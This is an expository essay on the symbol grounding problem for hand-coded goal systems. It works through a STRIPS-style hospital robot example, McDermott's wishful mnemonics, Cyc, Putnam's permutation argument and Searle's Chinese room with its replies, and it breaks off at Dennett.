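# The symbol grounding problem for hand-coded goal systems in symbolic AI

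## What a hand-coded goal system is

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a computer program come to stand for things in the world. It arises especially in symbolic AI, which is built from explicit symbols and rules that people write, as in logic-based planners and expert systems. Such a program can have a goal system, the part that specifies what outcomes it should bring about, separate from the part that works out how. A programmer might write in the goal that no human is harmed, using the symbols HUMAN and HARMED. Whether the program then protects anyone depends on what, if anything, connects these symbols, called goal terms, to people and injuries.

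The problem's name comes from psychology. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked whether a mind could be a system of symbols, and how their meanings could belong to the system itself and not only to the people who read them. The concern is more practical for a goal system, because a program can pursue its stated goal without error and still do nothing its programmer wanted if the goal's terms don't refer to what the programmer had in mind.

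### A planner and its goal

An automated planner is a convenient example of this because its goal is easy to see. The program takes a description of a situation, a description of the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The classical planning language is STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presents the original program, designed for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects.

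A STRIPS-style planner represents the world as a list of facts. Each fact, such as AT(CART, PHARMACY), consists of a predicate, which is a symbol for a property or relation, and the names it applies to. Simple planners also treat any fact missing from the list as false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

An action comes with preconditions, the facts that must be on the list before the planner may use it, and with effects. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes the usual division of the effects into an add list, holding the facts that become true, and a delete list, holding the facts that become false. Everything that neither list mentions stays as it was. If *s* is the current set of facts and *a* is an action, the next set is

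*s′* = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

that is, cross out the deletions and write in the additions. More than half a century after STRIPS the formula is still in use: *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) sets out its planning problems in just this way.

The remaining part is the goal, which *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) calls the goal formula. States in which the formula is true are goal states, and a solution is any sequence of actions that ends in one. The simplest way to find a solution is to search forward. The planner tries an action, computes the new list, tests the goal formula against it, and backs up to try another action when it reaches a dead end.

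### The hospital robot

Imagine a robot that moves supplies around a hospital. Its programmer has given it a standing goal:

for every x, if HUMAN(x) then not HARMED(x).

Goals in basic STRIPS are conjunctions of facts about named things, so they cannot include "for every x". Richer planners accept goals that do. Penberthy and Weld built one, called UCPOP, that also accepts actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. They proved it sound and complete, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the goal and that it can find a plan whenever one exists. Achieving the goal here means only that the formula comes out true on the planner's list.

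With only the standing goal, the robot would do nothing. No one is recorded as harmed at the start of the day, so the formula is already true and the planner returns an empty plan. In this example, the robot therefore also has to take a medicine cart to the ward, and a patient named Anna has fallen in the corridor. The whole problem fits in a few lines.

```
Facts:    HUMAN(ANNA)
          LYING-IN(ANNA, CORRIDOR)
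          AT(CART, PHARMACY)

Goal:     AT(CART, WARD), and
          for every x, if HUMAN(x) then not HARMED(x)

VIA-CORRIDOR   needs:    AT(CART, PHARMACY)
               deletes:  AT(CART, PHARMACY)
               adds:     AT(CART, WARD), and HARMED(x)
                         for every x with LYING-IN(x, CORRIDOR)

CALL-LIFT      needs:    nothing
               adds:     LIFT-OPEN

VIA-LIFT       needs:    AT(CART, PHARMACY), LIFT-OPEN
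               deletes:  AT(CART, PHARMACY)
               adds:     AT(CART, WARD)
```

The planner first checks whether the goal, AT(CART, WARD), is among the starting facts. It is not, so the planner starts searching. It cannot use VIA-LIFT because LIFT-OPEN is not among the starting facts. VIA-CORRIDOR is available, so the planner tries it.

The planner deletes AT(CART, PHARMACY) and adds AT(CART, WARD). Then it scans the list for strings of the form LYING-IN(x, CORRIDOR), finds one with ANNA in place of x, and adds HARMED(ANNA). It tests the goal again. The part about the cart passes. For the other part, the planner collects every name that follows HUMAN, which yields only ANNA, and looks for the string HARMED(ANNA). The string is there, so the test fails. No available action would remove the string, so the planner abandons this branch.

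The planner backs up and tries CALL-LIFT, which adds LIFT-OPEN to the list, then VIA-LIFT, which moves the cart to the ward. This time HARMED(ANNA) is not on the list, so it counts as false and the goal formula is true. The planner returns the plan CALL-LIFT, VIA-LIFT.

When the robot took the longer route, its planner matched ANNA in one place with ANNA in another, and added and deleted strings as the action descriptions required. A certain string ended up on one list and not on another. The planner never used the fact that Anna is a person, or that a loaded cart can break a leg, though anyone watching would think the robot took that route to avoid hurting a patient.

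Suppose Anna is back in bed and a visitor named Ben has fallen in the same spot. Somebody has entered LYING-IN(BEN, CORRIDOR), but nobody has entered HUMAN(BEN). The planner considers a route through the corridor and writes HARMED(BEN). It then collects the names that follow HUMAN, again finds only ANNA, finds no HARMED(ANNA), and accepts the plan, so the robot drives over Ben. The planner has made no mistake by its own standard, because the formula it was built to satisfy is true on its list. If somebody had entered HUMAN(LAMP7), the planner would have protected the lamp in the same way it protects Anna.

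Dropping the closed-world assumption, as some more careful planners do, does not solve the problem. Weld, Golden and Etzioni's *The XII Planner* describes a program that allows for gaps in its information and can act to fill them while it is still planning, though it assumes that the information it already has is correct. Such a planner could find out whether HUMAN(BEN) holds if somebody had given it a procedure for doing so, but designing that procedure takes someone who can already tell what is a person and what is not.

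Ben's case is easy to confuse with a more ordinary bug, a fault in the goal formula. Suppose the programmer adds an action TREAT(x), which deletes HARMED(x). The corridor is now open again even with Anna lying in it, because the robot can run her over and then treat her. HARMED(ANNA) is absent from the last state, so the goal formula is true. STRIPS-style goals concern only the state at the end of the plan, so they cannot express a goal such as "cook breakfast and never leave the house". This fault is serious, but a programmer can fix it by moving to a language in which goals also constrain the states along the way. No rewording of the formula would have helped Ben, because the formula was already the intended one and the fault was in what its terms were attached to.

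The strings are connected to the hospital at two points. A person at a keyboard or some sensing equipment puts the initial facts on the list, and later a routine makes the robot move. Between these points, the program only updates lists. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the routine, which is the code that moves the robot, from the operator, which is the description the planner works with. Applying VIA-LIFT during planning changes a list, while running the routine of the same name moves a cart.

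### Syntax and interpretation

Logicians have terms for the gap between the list and the hospital. The *syntax* of a formal language consists of the rules for building strings of symbols and for turning strings into other strings. These rules depend only on which marks appear and in what order. Every step in the trace above was syntactic.

An *interpretation* assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate (or, for a relation such as AT, a set of pairs). The set assigned to a predicate is its *extension*. Under an interpretation, every sentence of the language is true or false. In the interpretation the programmer has in mind, ANNA refers to a particular woman, the extension of HUMAN is the set of all people, and the extension of HARMED is the set of everything that has come to harm. The robot's standing goal is true exactly when those two sets have no member in common.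 Ben belongs to both, so the goal is false. The planner accepted its plan because it checked a list of names that did not match the extension.

*Reference* is the relation between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. It is a more demanding idea than interpretation. In formal logic, even a silly assignment of things to the robot's symbols counts as an interpretation. Claiming that HUMAN refers to people means claiming that one of these assignments is right and that something makes it right.

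Nilsson and Fikes give the example of a goal to push a box to place b, which they write as a formula stating that there is some u such that BOX(u) and AT(u, b). They say the predicates "have the obvious interpretation". The interpretation is obvious to a reader of English, but the program receives the formula without that remark. Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, make the same point with a database for assessing terrorist threats. Its users read the symbol nuclear_weapon as standing for nuclear weapons, but in a purely symbolic system that symbol has no more meaning of its own than waffle_blah.

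Most of the later debate relies on the definition of a symbol system in Harnad's paper, which has eight clauses. In short, a symbol system is a set of arbitrary physical tokens, single or strung together, that explicit rules combine and recombine according to shape alone. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and the whole system can be systematically interpreted as being about something. The hospital planner meets this definition. Nothing about the shape of ANNA suits it to stand for Anna. The action descriptions are explicit rules, stored in the same kind of tokens as the facts, and a reader can assign consistent meanings throughout the program.

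The requirement that rules be explicit matters especially for goals. Harnad's example is a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although no such rule is written inside it. A thermostat therefore has no hand-coded goal in this sense, whereas the robot's goal is written in a file, where a programmer can read it and change HUMAN to PATIENT.

The other clause is that the system must be interpretable as a whole. Johnston and Williams think the philosophical difficulty of the subject lies in this clause. They observe that ordinary databases satisfy it, as do the controllers of industrial robots, where each variable stands for something like a joint's position or a distance sensor's reading. Neural networks typically do not, because training shapes their inner units for performance, regardless of whether a person could assign each unit a meaning.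 To state the clause exactly, they use a function from parts of the program's state to their counterparts in the world, and they admit that what the function should map to is an open question. The clause requires only that an interpretation be possible, so a system can satisfy it fully even if a person does all the interpreting.

### The practical plan

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals make its actions benefit people and not harm them. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design from 2001, proposes the goal architecture that such a system would need. This architecture is not a list of definitions typed in by hand.

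Ten years later, a participant in the online debate about Friendly AI sketched a more down-to-earth project. The participant explicitly did not recommend the plan, but offered it as a concrete example for people who found the subject hopelessly abstract. It divides an AI into a problem-solving system and a goal system. The problem solver would grow by steady improvement from a large stock of facts and rules of thumb, in the manner of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running effort to write everyday knowledge down in formal statements. For the goal system, the project would hire professional ethicists, some managers, and lawyers experienced in drafting contracts to work out a mission statement together. Programmers and cognitive scientists would then encode the statement in the machine so that its symbols had their intended meanings.

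The plan covers that last step in a single sentence. One commenter called this "the whole problem", arguing that people do not know what they mean by "right", or even by "happiness" and "freedom", so the programmers would have nothing definite to put in.

This is a fair complaint about the mission statement, but it treats two problems as one. A committee may fail to settle what it means by a word, and even if it does settle this, the program may still contain only the word. Another participant, who worked on automated theorem proving, proposed writing human values as sentences of formal logic and proving mathematically that the AI's code would always preserve them, but granted that the proof would be useless if the sentences were badly chosen. Judging by the hospital robot example, well-chosen sentences would not be enough either. A proof could establish that the planner never returns a plan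 in which some name follows both HUMAN and HARMED, but this would not stop Ben from ending up under the cart.

HUMAN and HARMED test the step better than "happiness" does, because people agree about most cases of both. Suppose ethicists and lawyers have written definitions of "human" and "harm" that nobody disputes. A programmer takes these definitions and types HUMAN into the file that holds the goal. What else has to happen before that symbol refers to people?

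## What names and axioms can fix about a symbol's meaning

An English name does not make a symbol refer to people. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in 1976 that the whole field kept forgetting this. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, called the bad habit "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in an appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains these as names for what a programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it actually does. McDermott's examples included UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown, and is usually the first person misled. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

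The advice applies to data as well as to procedures. AI programs of the time often stored knowledge as a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, with entries such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Most of these programs were written in Lisp, which has a function called gensym that produces a new, meaningless symbol. McDermott suggested putting gensyms in key places to see whether the programmer still admired the system. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, for example, gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive.

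### Renaming the hospital robot's goal

Here is the hospital robot's problem after a thorough renaming, actions included.

```
Facts:    G101(G102)
          G103(G102, G104)
          G105(G106, G107)

Goal:     G105(G106, G108), and
          for every x, if G101(x) then not G109(x)

G111      needs:    G105(G106, G107)
          deletes:  G105(G106, G107)
          adds:     G105(G106, G108), and G109(x)
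                    for every x with G103(x, G104)

G112      needs:    nothing
          adds:     G110

G113      needs:    G105(G106, G107), G110
          deletes:  G105(G106, G107)
          adds:     G105(G106, G108)
```

The planner runs as before and returns the plan G112, G113. If the programmer makes the same substitutions in the table that pairs each action with a motor routine, the robot calls the lift and takes the long way round, as it did when the file was in English.

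Only the reader is worse off, and someone who receives this file without explanation can still work out a fair amount. G105 relates G106 to one thing before an action and to another afterwards, so G105 may well stand for location. Nothing with the property G101 is supposed to end up in condition G109. But G101 could mean "is a carpet" and G109 could mean "is dirty". G102 would then be a rug that somebody has spread out in the corridor, and the robot would be avoiding wheeling a muddy cart across it. Every line of the file fits this reading as well as the one about Anna.

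Every program runs the same after a consistent renaming, including any program whose symbols do refer to people, and brain cells carry no English labels either. So when the planner runs unchanged, that is no evidence that its symbols lack reference. The test shows only that their English names are a bad reason for thinking they refer. The programmer then has to look for a better reason in the facts, the rules, and any connection between the file and the ward.

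Yudkowsky extended the test in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). Given only G1071(G1072, G1073), nobody could tell whether the program was meant to represent hamburgers, apples or happiness. Yudkowsky wrote that if the English names are deleted, "they don't grow back". He then applied the same test to knowledge, using the example of an "Artificial Arithmetician" that stores the entry Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen and returns it when asked. If someone deletes the entry, the program can't give the answer until a person types it in again. A program that can add would work out the answer again, whatever names its numbers had.

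In the hospital, restoring a fact is different from restoring a name. If a clerk deletes HUMAN(ANNA) by mistake, no rule in the planner will bring it back, and Anna is left unprotected in the corridor, as Ben was. But suppose the robot has a device that can pick out people and writes G101(x) on the list whenever it finds one. The device can't restore the word "human", but if the clerk deletes the fact about Anna, it will write G101(ANNA) again. *Truly Part Of You* makes a similar point about beavers. Someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise the next one under any name, while someone who has only heard facts about beavers may not.

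The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's complaint in 2021, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to current language models, while allowing human-like terms as shorthand if their scope is explicit. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for these models were common and becoming more so. They argue that the assumptions behind these terms, such as the idea that a model has to reason in natural language, narrow the research.

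Both papers make McDermott's criticism about the vocabulary that people use to describe models from outside. His procedure of removing suggestive labels from a program does not apply directly, because no programmer typed a HUMAN node into a language model. The nearest equivalent would be to rename the benchmarks, so that a test of "understanding" became test G0034, and then ask what a high score on it shows.

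### The reply from structure

A defender of symbolic AI can accept all of this and reply that names were never supposed to determine a symbol's meaning. On this view, G1071(G1072, G1073) is impossible to interpret because it stands alone. If it were one of a million formulas that use the same symbols, there should be fewer sensible ways to read it.

Cycorp, the company behind Lenat's Cyc project, gave this answer explicitly in *MELD features* (1998), a guide to a formal language for Cyc's knowledge. The guide fully accepts McDermott's point. The names of constants mean nothing to the system and are "just scaffolding"; the concept green could just as well be named EMRG. The guide also warns readers not to guess what a constant means from its name. A constant named Function might stand for a mathematical function, a physiological one or somebody's role in a company, and the only way to find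 out is to look at the assertions about it. For Cycorp, a constant's meaning is the whole set of sentences in the knowledge base that involve it, including both those people typed in and those the program inferred.

This is more promising than it may sound. Nobody can finish the sentence "x is human if and only if", or at least nobody has done it to general satisfaction. But a programmer can write down many conditions that every human meets, and many others that only humans meet:

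if HUMAN(x), then x has a mother y, and HUMAN(y);

if x holds a driving licence, then HUMAN(x).

Each of these rules out some readings. The first rules out the carpet reading, because carpets do not have mothers. Cycorp's guide gives a similar example with a predicate for living in a dwelling, whose first argument must be an animal and whose second must be a shelter. A formula in which a potted plant lives in Karen's house will probably fail this check, although the guide adds that one can't be sure of this from the names.

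Patrick Hayes had set out the thinking behind this approach in his 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto". Hayes wanted researchers to write down, in logic, what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as liquids, support, shape, and being inside or outside something. Logicians call an interpretation that makes every axiom true a *model* of the axioms. A short list of axioms has an enormous number of models, most of them nothing like what its author had in mind. Adding an axiom can remove models but never add any. Hayes therefore asked for density, meaning a high ratio of facts to concepts, arguing that a sparse formalisation does not pin down the meanings of its symbols exactly enough. This ratio is a rough measure, since a logician can always split one fact into two.

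Hayes proposed that a committee do the work, with each member taking one cluster of closely related concepts. Colleagues admired the manifesto, but the committee never met. One obstacle was that everyday concepts are less settled than they look. Hayes describes a two-hour debate over whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room.

McDermott also worked in this logical tradition, and he drew a version of the criticism that had been made of others using the renaming test. According to Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, the linguist and computer scientist Yorick Wilks took McDermott's work as the leading example of the mistaken belief that a network of inferences could be enough for a system to have something in mind.

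### Cyc's million axioms

Unlike Hayes's committee, Lenat's team did meet. It began writing axioms in 1984 and continued for decades. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports about a hundred thousand concepts and a million hand-written axioms, the product of a person-century of work. That is roughly ten axioms per concept, but an axiom usually mentions several concepts, so a typical concept would appear in more than ten. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports tens of millions of rules.

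Lenat expected that once the knowledge base was large enough, the system would begin to learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and judges the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat continued to defend the approach, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues for combining language models with a system like Cyc, in which an auditor can trace every step of an inference back to its source.

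Cyc's failure counts only slightly against the reply from structure. The failed forecast was about learning, and a system could fall short of general intelligence even if its symbols referred. Cyc's commercial successes are no stronger as evidence for the reply. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the system flagging a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The inference is good, but employees had entered the chart, and investigators who read English took the output to be about two particular traders. Cyc would have derived the same strings from the same rule if the chart had shown where dolls were seated.

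The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made two criticisms of the project in 1991. The first was that Lenat's team proposed to do in a fairly modest time "what others spend lives on" (quoted in Copeland's critique, also called *CYC*), namely decide what kinds of things the world contains. The second challenges the reply from structure. Smith held that what a representation means depends on how a system uses it while taking part in the world, whereas the Cyc approach treated meaning as something that could be settled by what was written down. If Smith is right, adding axioms enlarges the knowledge base but still leaves it in need of a reader to interpret it.

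Copeland examined particular axioms and found them inadequate. Cyc's designers treated a substance such as gold as the set of all its instances. If all the gold in the universe vanished except for one philosopher's gold teeth, gold would then be identical to the set of those teeth, which is hard to accept.

Cyc's treatment of causes has a similar problem. The designers recorded "X causes Y" by attaching the label "causal" to the statement "if X then Y", which in standard logic is true whenever Y is true, whatever X is. Copeland imagines a french fry that Freddie has squashed with a fork. "If Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry squashes" is then true, because the fry did squash. A descending foot is also the right sort of event to squash a fry, so nothing in the scheme prevents a knowledge-enterer from labelling the statement "causal", even though Dan's foot never came near the fry.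 Copeland concludes that "causal" is only a tag for which Cyc has no semantics. The tag is therefore a wishful mnemonic, even though Cyc has a million axioms.

A logician might repair these faults one by one, but an older objection from the philosophy of language applies even to axioms without faults.

### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that no body of true sentences, however large, settles what its words refer to. He reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing whether the sentence is true. Readers can check every part of a smaller example.

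Suppose a world contains only Anna, Ben and two paperclips, and that Ben has come to harm and Anna is holding the first clip. A permutation sends each of these four things to one of the four, with no two going to the same place. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, including the one that leaves everything where it is. One of them swaps Anna with the first clip and Ben with the second, and we can reinterpret every symbol to match.

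| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ANNA | Anna | Clip 1 |
| BEN | Ben | Clip 2 |
| CLIP1 | Clip 1 | Anna |
| CLIP2 | Clip 2 | Ben |
| HUMAN | {Anna, Ben} | {Clip 1, Clip 2} |
| HARMED | {Ben} | {Clip 2} |
| HOLDS | {(Anna, Clip 1)} | {(Clip 1, Anna)} |

HUMAN(ANNA) is true under the intended interpretation because Anna belongs to the set of people. It is also true under the permuted interpretation, because ANNA now names Clip 1 and Clip 1 belongs to the new extension of HUMAN. HOLDS(ANNA, CLIP1) is true under both interpretations, and HARMED(ANNA) is false under both. The robot's standing goal, that nothing is both HUMAN and HARMED, is also false under both, because Ben is an exception under the intended interpretation and Clip 2 is an exception under the permuted one.

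This is no accident of the example. Write *I* for the intended interpretation, π for the permutation and *J* for the permuted interpretation. By construction, for any name *c* and any predicate *P*,

*J*(*c*) = π(*I*(*c*)) and *J*(*P*) = {π(*d*) : *d* ∈ *I*(*P*)},

and *J* treats relations the same way, pair by pair. A simple sentence *P*(*c*) is true under *I* when *I*(*c*) belongs to *I*(*P*). Because π never sends two things to the same place, this happens exactly when π(*I*(*c*)) belongs to the permuted set, which is to say when *P*(*c*) is true under *J*. The same goes for relations. Sentences with "not", "and", "or" and "if" take their truth values from their parts, so they agree too. This leaves "for every x". A thing *d* satisfies a formula under *I* exactly when π(*d*) satisfies it under *J*, and π reaches everything in the world, so if all things satisfy the formula under one interpretation,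 all things satisfy it under the other. Hence every sentence of the language keeps its truth value.

The proof applies to any number of axioms, so it also covers any that are added later. The axiom about mothers seemed to rule out the carpets only because the word "mother" kept its usual meaning, but Putnam's argument allows every word to be reinterpreted.

Of the 24 permutations of the two people and two paperclips, 4 leave the extension of HUMAN unchanged. These map people to people and paperclips to paperclips, with 2 ways to arrange each pair. Another 4 make HUMAN apply to exactly the paperclips, and the remaining 16 make it apply to one person and one paperclip. The fraction that leaves the extension unchanged is smaller in larger worlds. With ten people and ten paperclips, it is only one in 184,756.

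So axioms by themselves can fix at most a structure, meaning a pattern of properties and relations among unspecified objects. For some subjects this is enough. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that suitable axioms for the counting numbers determine their structure completely. Few mathematicians care which object is 7, but in a goal system it matters much more which objects the symbol HUMAN refers to.

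The permuted interpretation does not make the robot liable to start guarding paperclips, because the goal sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances on both readings. Suppose that Anna is hurt as well. The extension of HARMED gains Anna under the intended interpretation and, at the same moment, Clip 1 under the permuted one, though nothing has happened to Clip 1. This is because the permuted HARMED amounts to "is the counterpart of something that has come to harm". Any plan that really achieves the goal on one reading therefore achieves it on the other.

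Ben's accident in the corridor had a different cause, the missing entry HUMAN(BEN). A programmer who cares more about the system's conduct than about philosophy should worry mainly about failures like this one, where the list doesn't gain or lose entries when it should. Axioms don't guarantee correct entries either. They can let the system infer HUMAN(BEN) from another fact about Ben, but somebody or something has to supply that fact.

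### Is a causal link just more theory?

The natural response to Putnam is that something besides the axioms picks out the right interpretation. People, not paperclips, caused the programmer to start using the word "human", and a camera could cause HUMAN(x) to appear on the list when a person walks past. These causal links should favour people over paperclips as the interpretation.

A philosopher might respond that HUMAN refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to uses of HUMAN. Putnam anticipated this response in "Models and Reality" (1980) and answered that it is "just more theory". If it is added to the axioms as another sentence, the permutation will reinterpret "refers" and "causal" along with everything else, so the new sentence will be true while HUMAN still applies to the clips.

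David Lewis gave what I take most readers to find the convincing reply in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984).

Lewis pointed out that those who appeal to causation propose that an interpretation is correct only if the causal relation itself holds between a word and the things the interpretation assigns to it. They are not proposing to add a sentence about causation to the theory, so an interpretation that merely makes such a sentence true does not meet their condition.

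In the hospital example, a programmer can type CAUSES(PERSON, HUMAN-TOKEN) into the file, but this only adds another string that can be reinterpreted like the rest. The programmer can instead connect a camera, which stays connected however the symbols in the file are reinterpreted.

Lewis's reply seems right for the robot, because its builders can inspect both the file and the ward and see how they are connected. Putnam was targeting the whole of human language, including the words "cause" and "camera". That case is harder, because nobody can check how words connect to things without using language. Philosophers still disagree about it, but a programmer doesn't need to resolve it.

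Causal links also help Hayes's axioms constrain meaning. If a link fixes the extension of HUMAN as Anna and Ben, it eliminates 20 of the 24 permutations. If another link ties the name ANNA to Anna, only two remain, and they differ only in which paperclip is which. The axiom about mothers now restricts what "mother" can mean, because the extension of HUMAN is fixed. If a few terms already have reference, a dense web of axioms can extend it to others.

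### Rapaport's defence of syntax

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, argued that syntax is enough for understanding, in reply to John Searle's argument that running a program is not. Rapaport took semantics to be the matching of items in one domain, the symbols, with items in another, their meanings. A person who hears the name "Anna" matches it with a perception or memory of Anna, which is a state of the person's own brain. Both items are then inside a single system, and syntax is the study of relations among items inside a system. A computer could likewise store the string ANNA and an internal item derived from a camera image, and match the two by rule. On Rapaport's view, this matching is semantics, and human understanding is no different in kind.

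Fetzer summarises the philosopher Neal Jahren's objection that the defence assumes what it is supposed to prove, namely that natural language works in humans as it would on a computer. This is a fair challenge to the claim about people, but it does not settle what would follow for machines if the claim were true.

A goal system faces a more direct difficulty. Even if matching ANNA with the item from the camera is purely syntactic, the item is in the machine because Anna was standing in front of the lens, and no rule for matching strings can cause that. If the programmer removes the camera and types in a similar item by hand, the matching works exactly as before, but the robot has lost track of Anna. Rapaport may be right that the matching amounts to understanding of a sort, but the patients need the things the robot counts as HUMAN to be the people in the building.

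## The Chinese room and borrowed meaning

Rapaport's defence of syntax was a reply to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. If Searle was right, HUMAN and HARMED mean nothing to the hospital robot, however many axioms its programmer adds. The consequences for the patients are less obvious.

### The man with the rule book

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, criticized claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer no, because it stored a general description of what happens in restaurants. Searle objected to strong AI, the claim that a computer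 with the right program literally understands the story. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules the program, and they read what he hands back as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them. But Searle understands only the English stories. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

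The man in the room could also do the hospital planner's job. Suppose he is given the renamed file from McDermott's test, along with the planner's rules. He would follow the rules and return the usual plan, "G112, G113". He would have planned a route around a patient lying on the floor without knowing that the papers had anything to do with a hospital.

Searle later restated the argument as a short list of premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which the philosopher David Cole revised in 2024, sets them out roughly as follows:

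1. Programs are purely syntactic. They operate on symbols by shape alone.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax neither amounts to content nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, a program by itself neither amounts to a mind nor is enough to produce one.

The story about the room is meant to support premise 3. Many critics have instead objected to the step from programs to computers, because a running computer is a physical machine and not only a text. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point by parodying the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This reasoning fails because anyone carrying out a recipe also has flour and an oven.

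Searle answered that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, so the program alone does not supply whatever physical powers give a brain its understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. His conclusion concerns programs *by themselves*, but the hospital would install the planner with wheels, a table of motor routines and, ideally, a camera.

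### Derived and intrinsic meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Searle thought people's mental states have it in their own right. A person's belief that it is raining is about the weather whether or not anybody interprets it, so it has *intrinsic meaning*. The printed sentence "It is raining" is about the weather only because people read it that way, so it has *derived meaning*.

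Searle argued that a computer's symbols, like a printed sentence, get their meaning from people. If someone types in "2 plus 2" and the screen shows "4", the numeral stands for a number only because the people who built and use the computer take it that way. Harnad described such meaning as "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. He compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary.

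On this view, HARMED borrows its meaning from the programmer. That meaning is still useful because it gives people a standard for judging the robot's list. Omitting HUMAN(BEN) was an error only because the programmer meant HUMAN to cover everyone. If the programmer had meant it to cover patients and not visitors, the same list would have been correct. But the programmer's intention could not by itself add Ben to the list.

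### The systems reply

Searle had presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it, and he answered their objections in the paper. One of the most common was the *systems reply*, that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

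Searle answered by letting the man memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders might say that he contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding too.

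Searle's argument from memorizing the rules is less decisive than it looks. Cole asks what happens when people outside ask personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anybody understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, with different memories and opinions, so Searle's ignorance doesn't settle whether anybody does. This criticism of Searle's inference seems right, but it gives no positive reason to believe that a second mind exists, and Searle complained that the systems reply simply assumes one.

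Settling this dispute would do little for the patients. Even if the hospital planner as a whole understands its symbols, in the sense used by the systems reply, Ben is still missing from the list, and the list is the only place in the system where he could have appeared.

### The robot reply

Defenders of the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see with, and arms and legs to act with. Its symbols would then be connected to hamburgers and not only to other symbols.

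Searle first pointed out that adding a robot body means giving up the claim he was attacking, that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know either fact. He has more symbols to process but understands no more than before.

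The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man with a rule book may be the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, but that this doesn't make every link wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. Fodor and others, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, later developed theories on which an internal state means *kiwi*, roughly, because it has a suitable causal connection to kiwis. On such theories, a computer's states could have meaning even if nobody, including the computer, was aware of it. Searle never accepted these theories because he held that meaning requires at least the possibility of consciousness.

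Searle's answer concerns what the man inside the robot knows and doesn't dispute how the robot is wired. If Ben falls in front of the camera, the man receives a symbol, looks it up, and hands back another symbol that turns the wheels. This happens even though he doesn't know what the symbols mean. So even if Searle is right that nothing in the robot understands "human", the camera still lets Ben's presence in the corridor affect the route.

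### Dennett's vending machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between intrinsic and borrowed meaning. He thought that no meaning is intrinsic, including ours. In his view, people describe one another as having beliefs and desires because this predicts behaviour well, and they can describe a machine the same way for the same reason.

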